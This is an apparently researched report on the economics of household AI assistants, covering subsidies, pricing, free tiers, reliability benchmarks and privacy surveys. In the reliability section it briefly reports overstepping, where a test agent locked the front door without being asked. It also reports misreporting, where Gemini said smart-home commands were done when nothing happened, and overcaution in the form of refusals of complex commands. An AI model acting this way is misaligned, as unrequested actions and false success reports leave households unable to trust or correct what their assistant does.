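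| Subsidy | Buy now | Wait a year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $90 | Wait |
| $200, this year only | $250 | $90 | Buy |
| $200, permanently | $250 | $270 | Wait |

The permanent subsidy makes buying now $200 more attractive, but it also makes waiting $180 more attractive, so it favors buying now by only $20. If the subsidy had a deadline, it would not make waiting past that date more attractive.

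In Prince's simulations, a $200 subsidy that lasted one year raised first purchases that year by just over 60%, while a permanent one raised them by about 10%. If 84 of every 1,000 non-owners would have bought anyway, as in 2001, the one-year subsidy produces about 50 extra buyers and the permanent one about 8. Since the 84 also receive the subsidy, each extra buyer costs about $530 with the one-year subsidy and $2,200 with the permanent one. However, some of the 50 would have bought a year or two later without the subsidy.

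Other results from the model are hard to reconcile with such a large difference. A permanent 10% price cut would have raised first purchases by 32% in 1999 and 27% in 2001, about as much as a one-year cut. That cut would save $150 on a $1,500 computer, which is less than the subsidy. A permanent cut also makes every later upgrade cheaper, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the reasoning about the deadline is more convincing than the exact figures of 60% and 10%.

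The estimates also depend on Prince's formula for how households value quality and money, and on his assumptions that households knew how fast computers would improve and that improvement would stop after seven years. Changing the seven years to six or eight made little difference, and other values for the 90% did not fit the data significantly better. The sample was somewhat richer and better educated than the country as a whole. Nobody offered these households a subsidy, so the simulation can't be checked against a real scheme.

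In the model, rapid improvement had only a small effect on whether people waited to buy. If quality had been about to start doubling every year and a half instead of every two years, first purchases would have fallen by 4.2% in 1999 and 0.5% in 2001. Purchases by existing owners would have fallen by more, 6.4% and 3.9% in the same years, perhaps because owners have a working computer to use while they wait.

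People who subscribe to an agent have less reason to wait than computer buyers did. When the company improves its model, subscribers usually get the new version at no extra charge, and they can cancel if a competitor's agent becomes better. This weakens the earlier argument that a household that would gain $450 this year might still wait for an agent that needs half the supervision. The $450 already accounts for this year's set-up, so the household would keep that gain even if it switched agents next year and spent another six hours on set-up. Waiting makes more sense if the household doubts that the agent will save two hours a week or expects the price to drop.

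The price of dots dropped quickly. Forlini reports that before December they were available only on a $100-a-month plan. At that price, the household that saves two hours a week would have ended its first year $510 worse off, and would have needed to save about two hours and 40 minutes a week to break even. By waiting a little over two months, it could get the same kind of agent for $20. People can't simply switch to a new version of hardware, so they have more reason to wait before buying a speaker, and much more before buying a $20,000 robot.

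### Taxes, deposits and instalments

A household may want a product now but be unable to afford it. In Britain in early 1951, an average refrigerator cost £72.50 and an average electric washing machine £44.20, when a male manual worker earned about £8 a week. The refrigerator cost about nine weeks' wages and the washing machine about five and a half, according to Scott and Pavlisa (2025), in *Labor-Saving Durables, Women’s Labor-Force Participation, and Government Macroeconomic Policy*.

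Part of that price was tax. From 1951 to 1958 the British government taxed most household appliances at between half and two-thirds of their wholesale price, to hold down spending and so protect the pound's fixed exchange rate. It also limited credit, often by requiring a deposit of at least 50%. In 1959 even a semi-automatic washer cost about £120, so a buyer on credit might have to find £60 at once, or about four and a half weeks' wages. Between 1951 and 1965 the government changed the tax or the credit terms 18 times, which gave families a reason to wait for the next cut.

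In 1959 only 15% of households in England and Wales had a refrigerator and 29% had a washer, compared with 98% and 93% in the United States. Vacuum cleaners were much cheaper, and ownership was almost equal, at 71% in England and Wales and 73% in the United States. This suggests that British families did not object to appliances in general. American officials who studied the market then mainly blamed taxes and credit limits for the gap.

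Income per person was also about 30% higher in the United States. Many British kitchens were too small for a washer and a refrigerator, and better-off families could use a laundry and have the grocer deliver. Refrigerator ownership in Britain rose from 60% in 1969 to 96% in 1981, after taxes had fallen, but women's pay was also rising over that period. The restrictions clearly slowed the spread of these appliances, but it is hard to say by how many years.

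It also mattered who earned the money. In a 1953 survey, each extra £10 a wife earned was associated with a rise of 0.19 percentage points in the chance that the family had a washing machine, compared with 0.08 points for each extra £10 her husband earned. For refrigerators, the figures were 0.13 and 0.06 points. Scott and Pavlisa think the wife's earnings had a stronger association with ownership because they also reflected time she could no longer spend on housework.

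The survey did not show that wives who earned more relative to their husbands were more likely to have the appliances, as one would expect if spouses' relative earnings decided the purchase. Husbands' incomes were much larger than wives' and varied more. Having a husband who earned well above other husbands raised the chance of ownership more than having a wife who earned well above other wives. The survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show that a wife's pay rise led to a purchase. But if a similar pattern holds for AI agents, a family may be more likely to pay for one when the person who does the paperwork also has an income.

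American washer makers dealt with the high price by offering credit. According to Scott, an executive of the manufacturer Hurley claimed in 1922 that customers bought 95% of its washers on instalments, and the share at Maytag was about 75% during the 1920s. The makers and their electric-motor suppliers bought the instalment contracts from retailers at a small discount, so retailers got most of the money immediately while customers paid over time.

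Instalments also made the price easier to compare with the laundry bill. A 1940 trade article advised salesmen to point out that a woman who paid a laundry $1 a week could put about the same amount towards a washer. At that rate, ignoring interest, she would pay off a $79.50 machine in about a year and a half and then owe nothing. The comparison left out running costs and her own time. A subscription to an agent also spreads the cost, but the payments continue for as long as the household uses it. The household can stop at any time, whereas the washer buyer had to finish paying even if she disliked the machine.

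### What households pay now

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) lists ChatGPT's individual plans as Free, Go, Plus and Pro. Plus costs $20 and now includes dots. OpenAI launched its top plan, at $500 a month, at the same time as dots, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*. Few households could save enough time to justify that price. In the running example, the agent would have to save almost nine hours a week.

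Many people pay nothing directly, but the cost then falls on someone else.

| Assistant | What the household pays | Who else bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Free plan | Nothing | OpenAI's investors and paying customers, and increasingly advertisers |
| Muse, ordinary use | Nothing | Meta, which earns most of its money from advertising |
| Alexa+ with Prime | Nothing beyond the Prime fee | Amazon, which hopes to sell more and keep its members |
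| Dots, on the Plus plan | $20 a month | OpenAI, if a subscriber's tasks cost more than the fee covers |

In early 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements on its Free and Go plans in the United States. Advertising keeps the assistant free but may make it less useful. A household that asks for the cheapest dishwasher might instead be shown one whose maker paid to promote it. Commissions on purchases would create the same conflict of interest.

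Amazon bundles Alexa+ with Prime. When it announced the assistant in February 2025, it priced the service at $19.99 a month for people without Prime, more than the $14.99 a month that Prime then cost. A family that already had Prime for the deliveries could try Alexa+ at no extra cost.

### How many people pay

In December 2026 OpenAI said that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers and about 1.2 billion weekly users. In February it had reported more than 50 million subscribers, but that figure left out business plans, which the December total includes, according to Faisal (2026) in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. There were also more than 9 million paying business users in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Adding them gives about 59 million, so the number of paying subscribers grew by about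 70%. The paying share of weekly users rose from about 6.5% to just over 8%, or about one in twelve.

About 3% of American households paid for AI for personal use as of June, though the number was growing, according to *A handful of American households pay for AI* (Bisaha, 2026). That would be about 4 million households, which looks low compared with the number of individual ChatGPT subscribers. ChatGPT had 50 million of these in February, and if 15.7% were American, the same as the American share of its website traffic in 2025, nearly 8 million Americans subscribed. Some of them may have used ChatGPT mainly for work, and some households probably have more than one subscription. By either estimate, paying households were a small minority at a time when more than half of American adults used AI every week.

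The other households might still pay if there were no free plan. Suppose someone values a free chatbot at $30 a month and the $20 plan at $45. They stay on the free plan because the paid one costs $20 more but is worth only $15 more to them. If the free plan disappeared, they would pay the $20 and still be $25 ahead. The share of households that pay therefore counts only those who think the paid version is worth at least $20 a month more than the free one, and it understates how many would pay rather than go without.

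It is also possible that many free users value the chatbot at only a few dollars a month and would leave if it cost more. Ipsos found that most weekly users do only one or two quick tasks, even on their busiest day, which suggests this may be so. Users may value agents more if agents save them more time than chatbots do, but Muse's sign-ups can't show this because Muse is free.

### Can free assistants last?

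Agents cost more to run than chatbots because they take many steps to complete one task, and some keep working in the background. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes the personal agent Grok Bot, wrote on 1 November that the cost of serving the agent had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Grok Bot is growing fast*). He was replying to a customer whose usage allowance had run out four days early. Grok Bot had 800,000 paying weekly users in October, twice as many as in September, and they were using it more each week. On a flat subscription, heavier use makes a customer more expensive to serve but may not increase what the customer pays.

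SpaceX could also rent its computers to other companies, which are paying more each time they renew a contract. The company can't sell the computing time it uses for a household's errands. Forlini (2026) points out in *Musk says Grok Bot's costs are 'unsustainably high'* that local opposition to new data centres may keep capacity scarce.

OpenAI's finances are another reason for doubt. Forlini cites reports that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion from investors. The expected shortfall is about $37 per weekly user, or roughly $3 a month. This gives an idea of how much investors are contributing, but it isn't the cost of a free account because the shortfall also covers research and business customers.

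The cost of running assistants is falling fast. OpenAI says that on harder everyday tasks, such as booking classes and ordering groceries, its newer model GPT-6.2 Sol costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra, the model that originally ran dots. Since November, OpenAI has also sent dots' tasks to smaller models where possible. Osmonbekov reports that Meta expects to use computing ten times more efficiently within a year, though it admits that Muse is expensive to run now.

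An agent does not necessarily become cheaper to run when each task does, because people may give it more tasks. The entry price of dots fell to one-fifth, from $100 to $20, while the cost of a hard task fell to about one-seventh. If the $20 subscribers gave their dots 40% more hard tasks than the $100 subscribers had, those tasks would cost about the same share of the price as before. Many Plus subscribers were also already paying $20 before they got dots, so OpenAI now does more work for them without earning more, though it may still benefit if fewer of them cancel.

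Text chat seems fairly likely to stay free, because it is much cheaper to provide than agents and can earn companies something through advertising or later upgrades. *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗* (数码速览, 2026) reports that OpenAI removed the limit on the number of text chats for free users in August. The future of free agents is less certain. Meta and Amazon have large businesses that can fund them for years, but the companies would need to believe that the agents bring in sales or advertising.

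If costs stay high, companies may prefer to tighten usage limits before raising prices, since a headline price of zero or $20 attracts customers. SpaceX seems to have done this with Grok Bot. TechRadar's *Elon Musk throttled Grok Bot after its usage costs became ‘unsustainably high'* reports that by November some ChatGPT users were also complaining about new limits. A tighter limit hardly affects someone who asks for a recipe twice a week. But a family that relies on an agent for groceries and appointments and reaches its limit would have to do those jobs itself for the rest of the week or pay for a bigger plan.

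## Reliability: how many failures a household will put up with

A family whose agent has reached its usage limit knows that someone has to do the shopping, but if the agent orders the wrong groceries, the family may not find out until the bags arrive. In the decision rule, such mistakes are losses from failures, for which the earlier example allowed half an hour a week. Whether that is enough depends on how often the assistant fails and how much trouble each failure causes.

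### Once is not every time

An assistant is capable of a task if it can do it at least once. It is reliable if it does the right thing every time. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent. Then over k attempts

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

chance of success every time = p^k

*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds 70% of the time at rebooking a flight. In three attempts, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once but only a 34% chance of succeeding every time. A company could therefore easily film a successful demonstration of an agent that would probably fail at least once for a traveller with three flights to rebook.

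The table shows what different success rates mean for a household that makes 20 requests a day, or 140 a week. The last column treats each step of a longer task as a separate request.

| Success per request or step | Failures | Chance of a day without a failure | Chance that a ten-step task succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 8 a week | 29% | 54% |
| 98% | 3 a week | 67% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 in about 7 weeks | 98% | 99% |

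If errors were independent, each step of a ten-step task would have to succeed 99.8% of the time for the whole task to succeed 98% of the time. But errors often cluster. An agent that misreads a date at the first step may get the next nine wrong too, and those ten errors spoil only one task, when they could have spoiled ten if spread out. An agent that gets 98% of steps right could therefore complete more than the 82% of ten-step tasks expected with independent errors. The rate would also be higher if the agent noticed and corrected some of its own mistakes.

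### What a failure costs

If a household knows roughly how often a type of request works, it gains from making the request when

p × time saved > (1 − p) × time lost in a failure

So p has to be greater than the time lost divided by the sum of the time saved and the time lost. The times in the next table are invented, including the half hour the agent saved on groceries in the earlier example.

| Request | Saved if it works | Lost if it fails | Success rate needed |
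|---|---|---|---|
| Play a song | 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 33% |
| Order the week's groceries | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 67% |
| Turn on a light | 5 seconds | 15 seconds | 75% |
| Lock the front door at night | 30 seconds | 5 hours | 99.8% |

The five hours are a guess at the average loss from leaving the door unlocked all night, which usually does no harm but occasionally leads to a burglary. A wrong grocery order causes far more trouble than a failed light command, but the light command needs a higher success rate because it saves so little over using the wall switch. It saves much more for someone who can't easily reach the switch, so a lower success rate would do.

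A mistake wastes less time when people can easily notice and reverse it. Anyone in the room can hear a wrong song and stop it in seconds, but nobody may notice an unlocked door until morning, and locking it then doesn't undo a burglary. A false report of success is worse than a refusal because the failure is harder to notice. In September 2026, some people who controlled their homes from a smartwatch found that Google's Gemini reported carrying out a command when nothing had happened (McNeal, 2026, *Wear OS users can't get Gemini to control their smart home*).

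An assistant can ask for confirmation before it acts. At three seconds each, confirming all 140 requests would take seven minutes a week, which is far too much for songs and lights. Confirming two door commands a day would take 42 seconds a week. Confirmation works only if people listen to the question, and the experiments on approving agents' actions suggest that they often don't.

It isn't always clear what counts as a failure. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026) describes a test in which a home-control agent was told to save energy if nobody was home. It turned off the appliances, as intended, but also issued a command to lock the door. Many households would welcome this, but it could lock out someone who had stepped into the garden without a key.

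### The standard that telephones set

Reliability was the sixth of the seven challenges that Edwards and Grinter set out in 2001. They pointed out that televisions, telephones, washing machines and microwave ovens hardly ever crash, and that simplicity isn't the reason. A digital television set-top box had several processors to decompress and decrypt the signal, draw the picture and communicate with the provider, yet it was much more dependable than a desktop computer.

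Part of the reason was that makers could not easily repair a faulty product once it was in someone's kitchen. A washing machine company that recalled its machines as often as software companies issued patches would probably have gone out of business. Telephone and television companies also kept most of the complexity in the network, where their engineers could maintain it. Lucent aimed for its 5ESS telephone switch to work 99.9999% of the time, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year, though Edwards and Grinter put it at less than 10 seconds. To meet that goal, Lucent had to design the switch so that engineers could upgrade it while it was handling calls, and parts of the system were used only to detect signs of trouble. Consumer magazines also exposed unreliable appliances, and regulators could punish a utility for poor service.

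These pressures are weaker for AI assistants. A company can update a speaker overnight, so it loses less by releasing one with faults. But updates can also cause faults. A September 2026 headline in Fortune's *smart home* coverage reported complaints to Samsung about spoiled food after an update disabled some of its AI refrigerators. Another update might fix the refrigerators, but it would not make up for the lost food. Because the complexity is kept in the network, one fault can also affect many homes at once. In July, for example, an Alexa outage cut the assistant's connection to Ring security devices (Younker, 2026, *Amazon Alexa was down*).

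The telephone companies also had an easier job because their network did not have to infer whom a caller wanted to reach. Their standard measured whether the network was working. An assistant can be available all year and still turn on the wrong lamp. Edwards and Grinter addressed this kind of error in their seventh challenge, arguing that a home that infers what people want will sometimes be wrong, so the people in it need to be able to predict what it will do and override it.

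They also noted that people put up with crashes from computers that they would not accept from a telephone. People may therefore be more patient with a chatbot on a laptop than with a speaker in the kitchen, which replaced a radio, a timer and a light switch that nearly always worked.

### Why new assistants failed at old commands

Many households also compare a new assistant with the one it replaced. In a Verge article reprinted in Digitpatrox's *How AI broke the smart home in 2025* (2025), Jennifer Pattison Tuohy described asking Alexa+ to run a coffee routine on a Bosch machine. Alexa+ had not done this reliably since the upgrade, and it gave a different reason for failing almost every time. Yet when told "I want it dimmer in here and warmer", it could adjust both the lights and the thermostat.

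Mark Riedl, a professor at Georgia Tech, told Tuohy that the older assistants were "template matchers". They listened for a keyword followed by one to three more words, such as "play radio" and then the name of a station. A request that fitted the template produced the same result each time.

Controlling a device is harder for a language model. It first has to interpret the request, and because its output is partly random, it may interpret the same words differently on different days. It then has to write an instruction in exactly the form that the device's software accepts. Riedl suggested that this second step gives it another chance to make a mistake. Companies could reduce the randomness, but the assistant would then be worse at conversation and bedtime stories, which Amazon and Google also advertise.

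The older assistants were reliable partly because people had learned how to talk to them. New Atlas' *Domesticating AI* gives a first-hand account of telling Alexa to turn the kitchen light on and then to "turn it off", and being told that there was no device called "it". A language model running in the same house now understands the second request. Counting failed commands would understate how limited the old systems were, because it would leave out everything people had given up asking for.

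Dhruv Jain of the University of Michigan, whose research has also found the newer assistants less reliable, told Tuohy that they would never be as accurate at fixed commands as the older technology. Jain sees it as an open question whether they can do enough other things to make up for that.

Evidence from the Chinese company Xiaomi suggests that the loss of accuracy is avoidable. *MiCU* (2026) describes a small language model that now interprets all the commands in Xiaomi's smart home service. Users corrected its actions 37% less often than the baseline system's. This measure is imperfect, since some people may walk to the switch instead of correcting the assistant, but it comes from real homes and a service with about 1.7 million page views a day. Xiaomi's model also only has to understand home commands. Most of its remaining mistakes came from choosing the wrong device when several could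 fit.

Another solution is to keep both technologies. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes an open-source system that sends each request to an ordinary program first, and to a language model only if the program can't process it. The program handles "Turn on the kitchen light" itself but passes "It's dark in the kitchen, can you help?" to the model. The system therefore handles the household's most common requests as reliably as before, and faster than if they went through the model.

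### Late 2026

Tuohy's article appeared in December 2025, when Alexa+ and Gemini for Home were both still in early access. Nearly a year later, simple commands were still failing. A few weeks after the smartwatch fault, which Google said it had fixed, some drivers found that they could no longer control their homes from the car with Gemini (Horne, 2026, *Gemini's rough patch with smart home controls has spread to Android Auto*). Keverenge (2026, *Google is working to fix two more frustrating Home bugs*) reported that some routines failed to run after an alarm, and that lights with non-English names had stopped responding to voice commands.

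Riedl's explanation probably doesn't cover all of these. The smartwatch fault did not seem to affect phones or speakers, so it looks more like an ordinary software bug than the result of a model interpreting words at random. Such bugs are usually easier to fix, but more may keep appearing in a new assistant that changes every few weeks.

In November Google released changes aimed more directly at misunderstandings. Gemini for Home should now refuse fewer complex commands, and it can ask which device someone means when several match (Keverenge, 2026, *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers*). The update also fixed rare cases in which Gemini had not actually set a sleep timer. By the end of the month, Keverenge described some users as starting to like the assistant, mainly because it had become faster.

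mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) describes how Martin Thalberg, a longtime Alexa user with several Echo devices, switched Alexa+ off after a week. Thalberg had used the old Alexa for lights, timers, alarms, the shopping list and the radio, and thought the upgrade had spoiled exactly the things that used to work.

The problem has therefore lasted into late 2026, though it seems to be shrinking. These reports describe faults without counting successful commands, so it is hard to tell from them whether Gemini for Home fails 1% of the time or 10%.

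### Tests in simulated homes

Benchmarks give failure rates, though not for the products people have at home. *SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and several universities, tested 13 language models on 1,100 tasks in simulated homes. The homes ranged from small apartments to one with 31 rooms and 135 devices. A control task counted as a success only if the right devices ended up in the right state and no other device changed. An earlier benchmark, *HomeBench* (2025), counted a request as successful only if every operation in it succeeded, so turning off five lamps out of six was a failure.

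The table shows the share of tasks that three of the 13 models completed when they had to look up the state of the home themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average of all 13, and Qwen3.5-4B was the smallest model tested.

| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple control | 94.0% | 93.3% | 69.3% |
| Control of several devices, with conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% | 45.6% |
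| Vague requests | 92.0% | 91.3% | 72.0% |
| Automations | 64.0% | 68.7% | 21.3% |
| Follow-up requests | 88.5% | 85.0% | 65.0% |
| Remembered preferences | 86.0% | 80.0% | 57.0% |
| Questions about the home | 88.0% | 92.0% | 76.0% |
| Average | 85.2% | 84.1% | 56.5% |

At a 94% success rate, a household making 20 simple requests a day would see about eight failures a week. In the earlier table, that rate is good enough for songs and lights but far too low for the front door.

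Automations, which are standing rules such as turning on the staircase lights when a sensor detects motion in certain rooms, are a bigger worry. Even the leading model got about a third of them wrong. People are usually there to see a spoken command to a lamp fail, but they may not notice a faulty heating rule until the first cold night, when they may have forgotten setting it.

The models were also less reliable in larger homes. When Gemini 3.1 Pro received a full description of the home at the start, its success rate fell from 95.3% in the simplest homes to 83.8% in the most complex one. Assistants may therefore be least reliable in the households that have bought the most connected devices.

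Real products may do better than these scores suggest, because some of the simple commands in the test used deliberately messy wording, companies add safeguards around their models, and newer models have come out since. But the results fit the complaints from homes fairly well, since choosing between devices and running routines are among the weak points in both.

### The same task twenty times

A score of 94% could mean that an assistant fails at the same few requests every time, or that any request may fail on any day. Consistent failures are easier for a household to work around, because people can learn to use the switch for the one lamp that never responds.

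To tell these apart, researchers have to repeat each task. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, the highest share of any model, but its estimated chance of solving a task 20 times in a row was only 17.6%. That estimate was 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which originally powered dots, and 47.5% for Claude Opus 5.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of all its attempts. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. Its estimated chance of doing so was much higher because it could do nearly half of the tasks almost every time and seldom managed most of the others. Kimi-K3 could do more, but its successes were much harder to predict. If the same pattern holds for household tasks, GPT-6 Astra could be the better choice for paying bills, despite its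 narrower range.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a similar gap on a different set of tasks. A Claude Sonnet agent solved 24 of the 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five.

It is less clear whether reliability improves as models become more capable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted two sets of tasks five times, one in research using web browsing and files and the other in airline customer service. Accuracy rose a good deal over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in research.

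Part of that result comes from how they define reliability. For a task that succeeds a fraction p of the time, their consistency score is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that improved from never doing a task to doing it four times out of five would therefore drop from 1 to 0.36, though most households would be glad of the change. The measure is useful for the narrower purpose of showing whether people can know in advance what they will get.

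The agents mostly coped well when a tool failed or returned an error, but many did worse when the researchers reworded the request. Family members phrase things differently, so an assistant might work for the parent who set it up but fail for everyone else. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violation was getting a charge or refund wrong. Newer models broke the rules much less often, and most violations were not severe.

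Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does without supervision. One that succeeds 90% of the time may be useful if someone checks its work, but not if it acts alone. A more reliable agent would therefore reduce the checking a household has to do, as well as the number of failures.

### When people give up

Joy, Ammari and Sheehan (2025) interviewed nine early buyers of AI assistants for *Beyond the Hype*. Most had a Rabbit R1, a $199 pocket device that was supposed to order food and call taxis on request. Some had a Humane AI Pin, a wearable assistant that projects text onto the user's palm, or subscribed to Ohai, which manages family calendars, or Docus, which gives medical information.

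The general-purpose devices often failed at the tasks people bought them for. The Rabbit could not reliably book an Uber. One owner, who had expected it to reorder a pizza from past orders, was disappointed and looked forward to joining a class action lawsuit. Another buyer returned the AI Pin, which was hard to use in bright light.

The people who got the most from their assistants had found a narrow job for them. A nurse used the Rabbit only to record notes, then had ChatGPT summarize the recordings for medical records, and reported getting through 12 patients' records in an hour. A father relied on Ohai to combine his Google and Apple calendars, which nothing else had done well. The Docus subscriber put its success rate at "50/50" but said he was not disappointed. When Docus failed to answer a medical question, it told him to see a doctor, so the failure did him little harm.

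A sample of nine men who all bought early can't show how many buyers give up, but their reactions depended on more than the failure rate. A 50% success rate was tolerable when an answer was useful and a failure was obvious and had little consequence. A device that couldn't do what its advertisements had promised lost its owner's trust, even if other features worked.

First impressions may matter because a new owner doesn't know the success rate and has to judge it from a few days of use. If an assistant succeeds 94% of the time, a household that makes 20 requests on the first day has a 71% chance of seeing at least one failure. At a 98% success rate, the chance is 33%. Some households will be unlucky early and stop using an assistant that would have been worth keeping.

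There is less evidence on what happens over years. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026), a long-term case study of smart speaker use in Down syndrome, describes a device that became part of everyday routines through reminders and scheduled prompts. Conversations broke down partly because Alexa usually treated each sentence as a new request, while people expected it to remember the previous one. Newer assistants based on language models should be better at remembering earlier requests. The case study shows that regular use can continue despite frequent misunderstandings, but not how many other households stop using their speakers. Alexa's main use was playing music, where users can respond to a failure by asking again.

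## Privacy and security: whether concern slows adoption or only changes use

When a speaker lights up though nobody has called it, its owners lose no time, but they wonder what it has just recorded and who might hear it. In the decision rule, this worry is the value of lost privacy, which would have to exceed $450 in the first year to deter the household that saves two hours a week. It is hard to tell how many households value their privacy that highly, because people express worry much more often than they act on it.

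### Who could learn what

People who worry about privacy at home may be thinking of what a company collects, what household members learn about each other, or what an intruder could do. The table shows roughly what a company, a household member, and an intruder could each access through three kinds of product.

| Product | The company | Others in the home | An intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker | Recordings, transcripts, times of use | Past requests, calendars, shopping lists | Stored recordings and any linked accounts |
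| Camera | Video, and what software infers from it | Who came home when, and what they did | A view of the rooms, and when the house is empty |
| Agent with access to email and payments | Messages, receipts, appointments, purchases | Gifts, medical letters and spending, if they share the account | The mailbox, the family's money, and other accounts |

A measure that addresses one privacy or security concern may do nothing for the others. Deleting recordings from a company's servers doesn't stop a parent from using the doorbell camera to see when a teenager came home. A strong password keeps strangers out of the account but doesn't change what the company stores. A robot adds another concern if an employee can see through its cameras while guiding it.

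### What people without the devices say

Privacy slows adoption only if people are concerned about it, their concern changes what they decide, and those decisions leave fewer homes using assistants than there would otherwise be.

People are clearly concerned about privacy, but how much concern they report depends on how they are asked. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, commissioned a three-week online forum with 100 smart speaker users for *Smart speakers research with the public* (2022). When the researchers gave them a list of possible concerns, 67 put someone listening to private conversations among their top three, 53 chose companies using their data, and only 12 had no concerns. But few had raised the subject before they saw the list, and several said taking part had made them think about it more.

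Surveys that ask non-users for their reasons better show whether concern affects decisions. Eurostat's *Use of Internet of Things by individuals* (2025) covers connected devices in the European Union, including televisions and watches as well as speakers. Far more non-users said they had no need for such devices than mentioned privacy or cost. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) asked people who had not used generative AI for their main reason, and again most saw no need. Spain's statistics office, INE, has asked similar questions about both kinds of product, and an official Dutch survey, described in Industrial News' *Netherlands leads smart home device use in Europe*, asked about smart devices at home.

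| Survey | Product | No need | Cost | Privacy or security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, EU, 2024 | Connected devices | 41% | 9% | Privacy 8%, security 7% |
| INE, Spain | Connected devices | 34% | 16% | Privacy 23%, security 22% |
| Industrial News, Netherlands | Smart home devices | about 75% | over 25% | over 25% |
| Eurostat, EU, 2025 | Generative AI, main reason only | 64% | – | 7% |
| INE, Spain | Generative AI, several reasons allowed | 67% | – | 44% |

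Not all of the figures can be compared across rows. The Spanish figures for connected devices, for example, are shares of all internet users, including those who have such devices. Comparing the reasons within each row is safer. "No need" is the most common reason in every row, and privacy is about as common as cost or somewhat more common.

In the two rows on generative AI, 7% of respondents chose privacy or security when they could give only their main reason for not using it, and 44% did when they could give several. The share who saw no need hardly differed. Spain may be unlike the rest of the EU, but a gap that large probably comes mostly from the question format. For many people, privacy seems to be a second reason not to use generative AI, which they had little wish to use anyway.

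Privacy concern keeps a household from adopting an assistant only if the household would otherwise have adopted one. Surveys can overstate this effect. The household that would save only one hour a week, for example, might well tick privacy in a survey that allowed several answers, but it would not subscribe even with perfect privacy. Surveys can also understate the effect. Someone who would gain $20 from an assistant but values the lost privacy at $30 may honestly answer "I don't need it", although they would have adopted the assistant if it involved no loss of privacy.

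Most of the people whose decision could depend on privacy already want the product. *6 Reasons Consumers Don't Own Smart Speakers, and Which Ones Matter* reports an older American survey that looked separately at people who wanted a smart speaker but didn't have one. Price was a barrier for 53% of them, down from 60%, while the shares who mentioned privacy and security had risen. Since these people were already interested, price and privacy were a large part of their reasons for not owning one.

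As assistants improve, surveys could find that privacy is a more common reason among households that refuse one, even if it keeps out no more homes than before. Suppose that, leaving privacy aside, the yearly net value of an assistant is spread evenly across households from a loss of $500 to a gain of $500, and that every household values the privacy it would lose at $100 a year. Then 40% adopt, compared with 50% if privacy were no issue, so privacy accounts for one in six of the 60% who refuse. If better assistants add $300 to the value for every household, 70% adopt, compared with 80% if privacy were no issue. Privacy still keeps out 10% of households, but they are now one in three of those who refuse.

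The more worried partner may have less say in whether a household gets an AI assistant. HuffPost UK's *Far More Men Than Women Use Generative AI. But Why?* reports that 17% of women and 11% of men in Britain had concerns about using generative AI, and husbands and fathers often install the household's devices.

### Muting, unplugging and moving the speaker

Owners' behaviour suggests most concern is too weak to make them give up a device. About a quarter of the people in Ofcom's forum did nothing to manage the risks, and few of the others did much. Those who acted mostly changed their own habits, such as by turning off the microphone, having private conversations elsewhere or refusing to buy anything by voice. One woman sometimes put a thick blanket over her speaker. Only about a third knew they could delete their recordings.

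Of the 100 users, 53 had more than one speaker and 67 had listed eavesdropping as a top concern, so at least 20 of those with that concern had more than one speaker. Some of the extra speakers were gifts, but their owners still plugged them in. Nationally, the share of households with a smart speaker rose from 22% in 2020 to 39% in 2022, according to Advanced Television's *Research*.

Ofcom also sent speakers to 15 people who had never owned one. Most had seen no point in buying one, and privacy was a secondary worry. After a week with the speaker, some of those who had worried were still wary, while others accepted the risk. One woman said she still didn't know what information it stored but had "decided not to care". But the researchers excluded anyone who firmly rejected smart speakers, so the study leaves out the people most likely to have been put off by privacy concerns.

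Owners in Saudi Arabia seem to take more precautions. In *Unplug, Mute, Avoid*, Alorini, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied 16 smart speaker users in Riyadh and Jeddah, 13 of them men. The participants kept privacy diaries, marked maps of their homes and wrote down how they would react to invented situations, such as a speaker that overhears plans for a family gathering and orders the food. The researchers then interviewed them for about 35 minutes each.

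Muting and unplugging were common. Some participants did not trust the mute button, and one woman unplugged the speaker instead. Several kept the speaker in a bedroom so that guests could not use it or be overheard, though others thought a bedroom was the worst place for a microphone. One young man had not told his family that he owned a speaker. Another participant recalled a female visitor who was uncomfortable near a device with a camera. In the hypothetical case of the food order, people said they would cancel it, remove their credit card or turn off shopping.

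All 16 participants owned a speaker, so Alorini and colleagues can't show how many Saudi households refuse to have one. They do show that concern can make a speaker less useful to a household that already has one. A household that unplugs its speaker for an hour when guests arrive still uses it regularly. But if the speaker stays unplugged until someone needs it, it is slower to use than a phone, and the household may soon stop using it without ever deciding to give it up.

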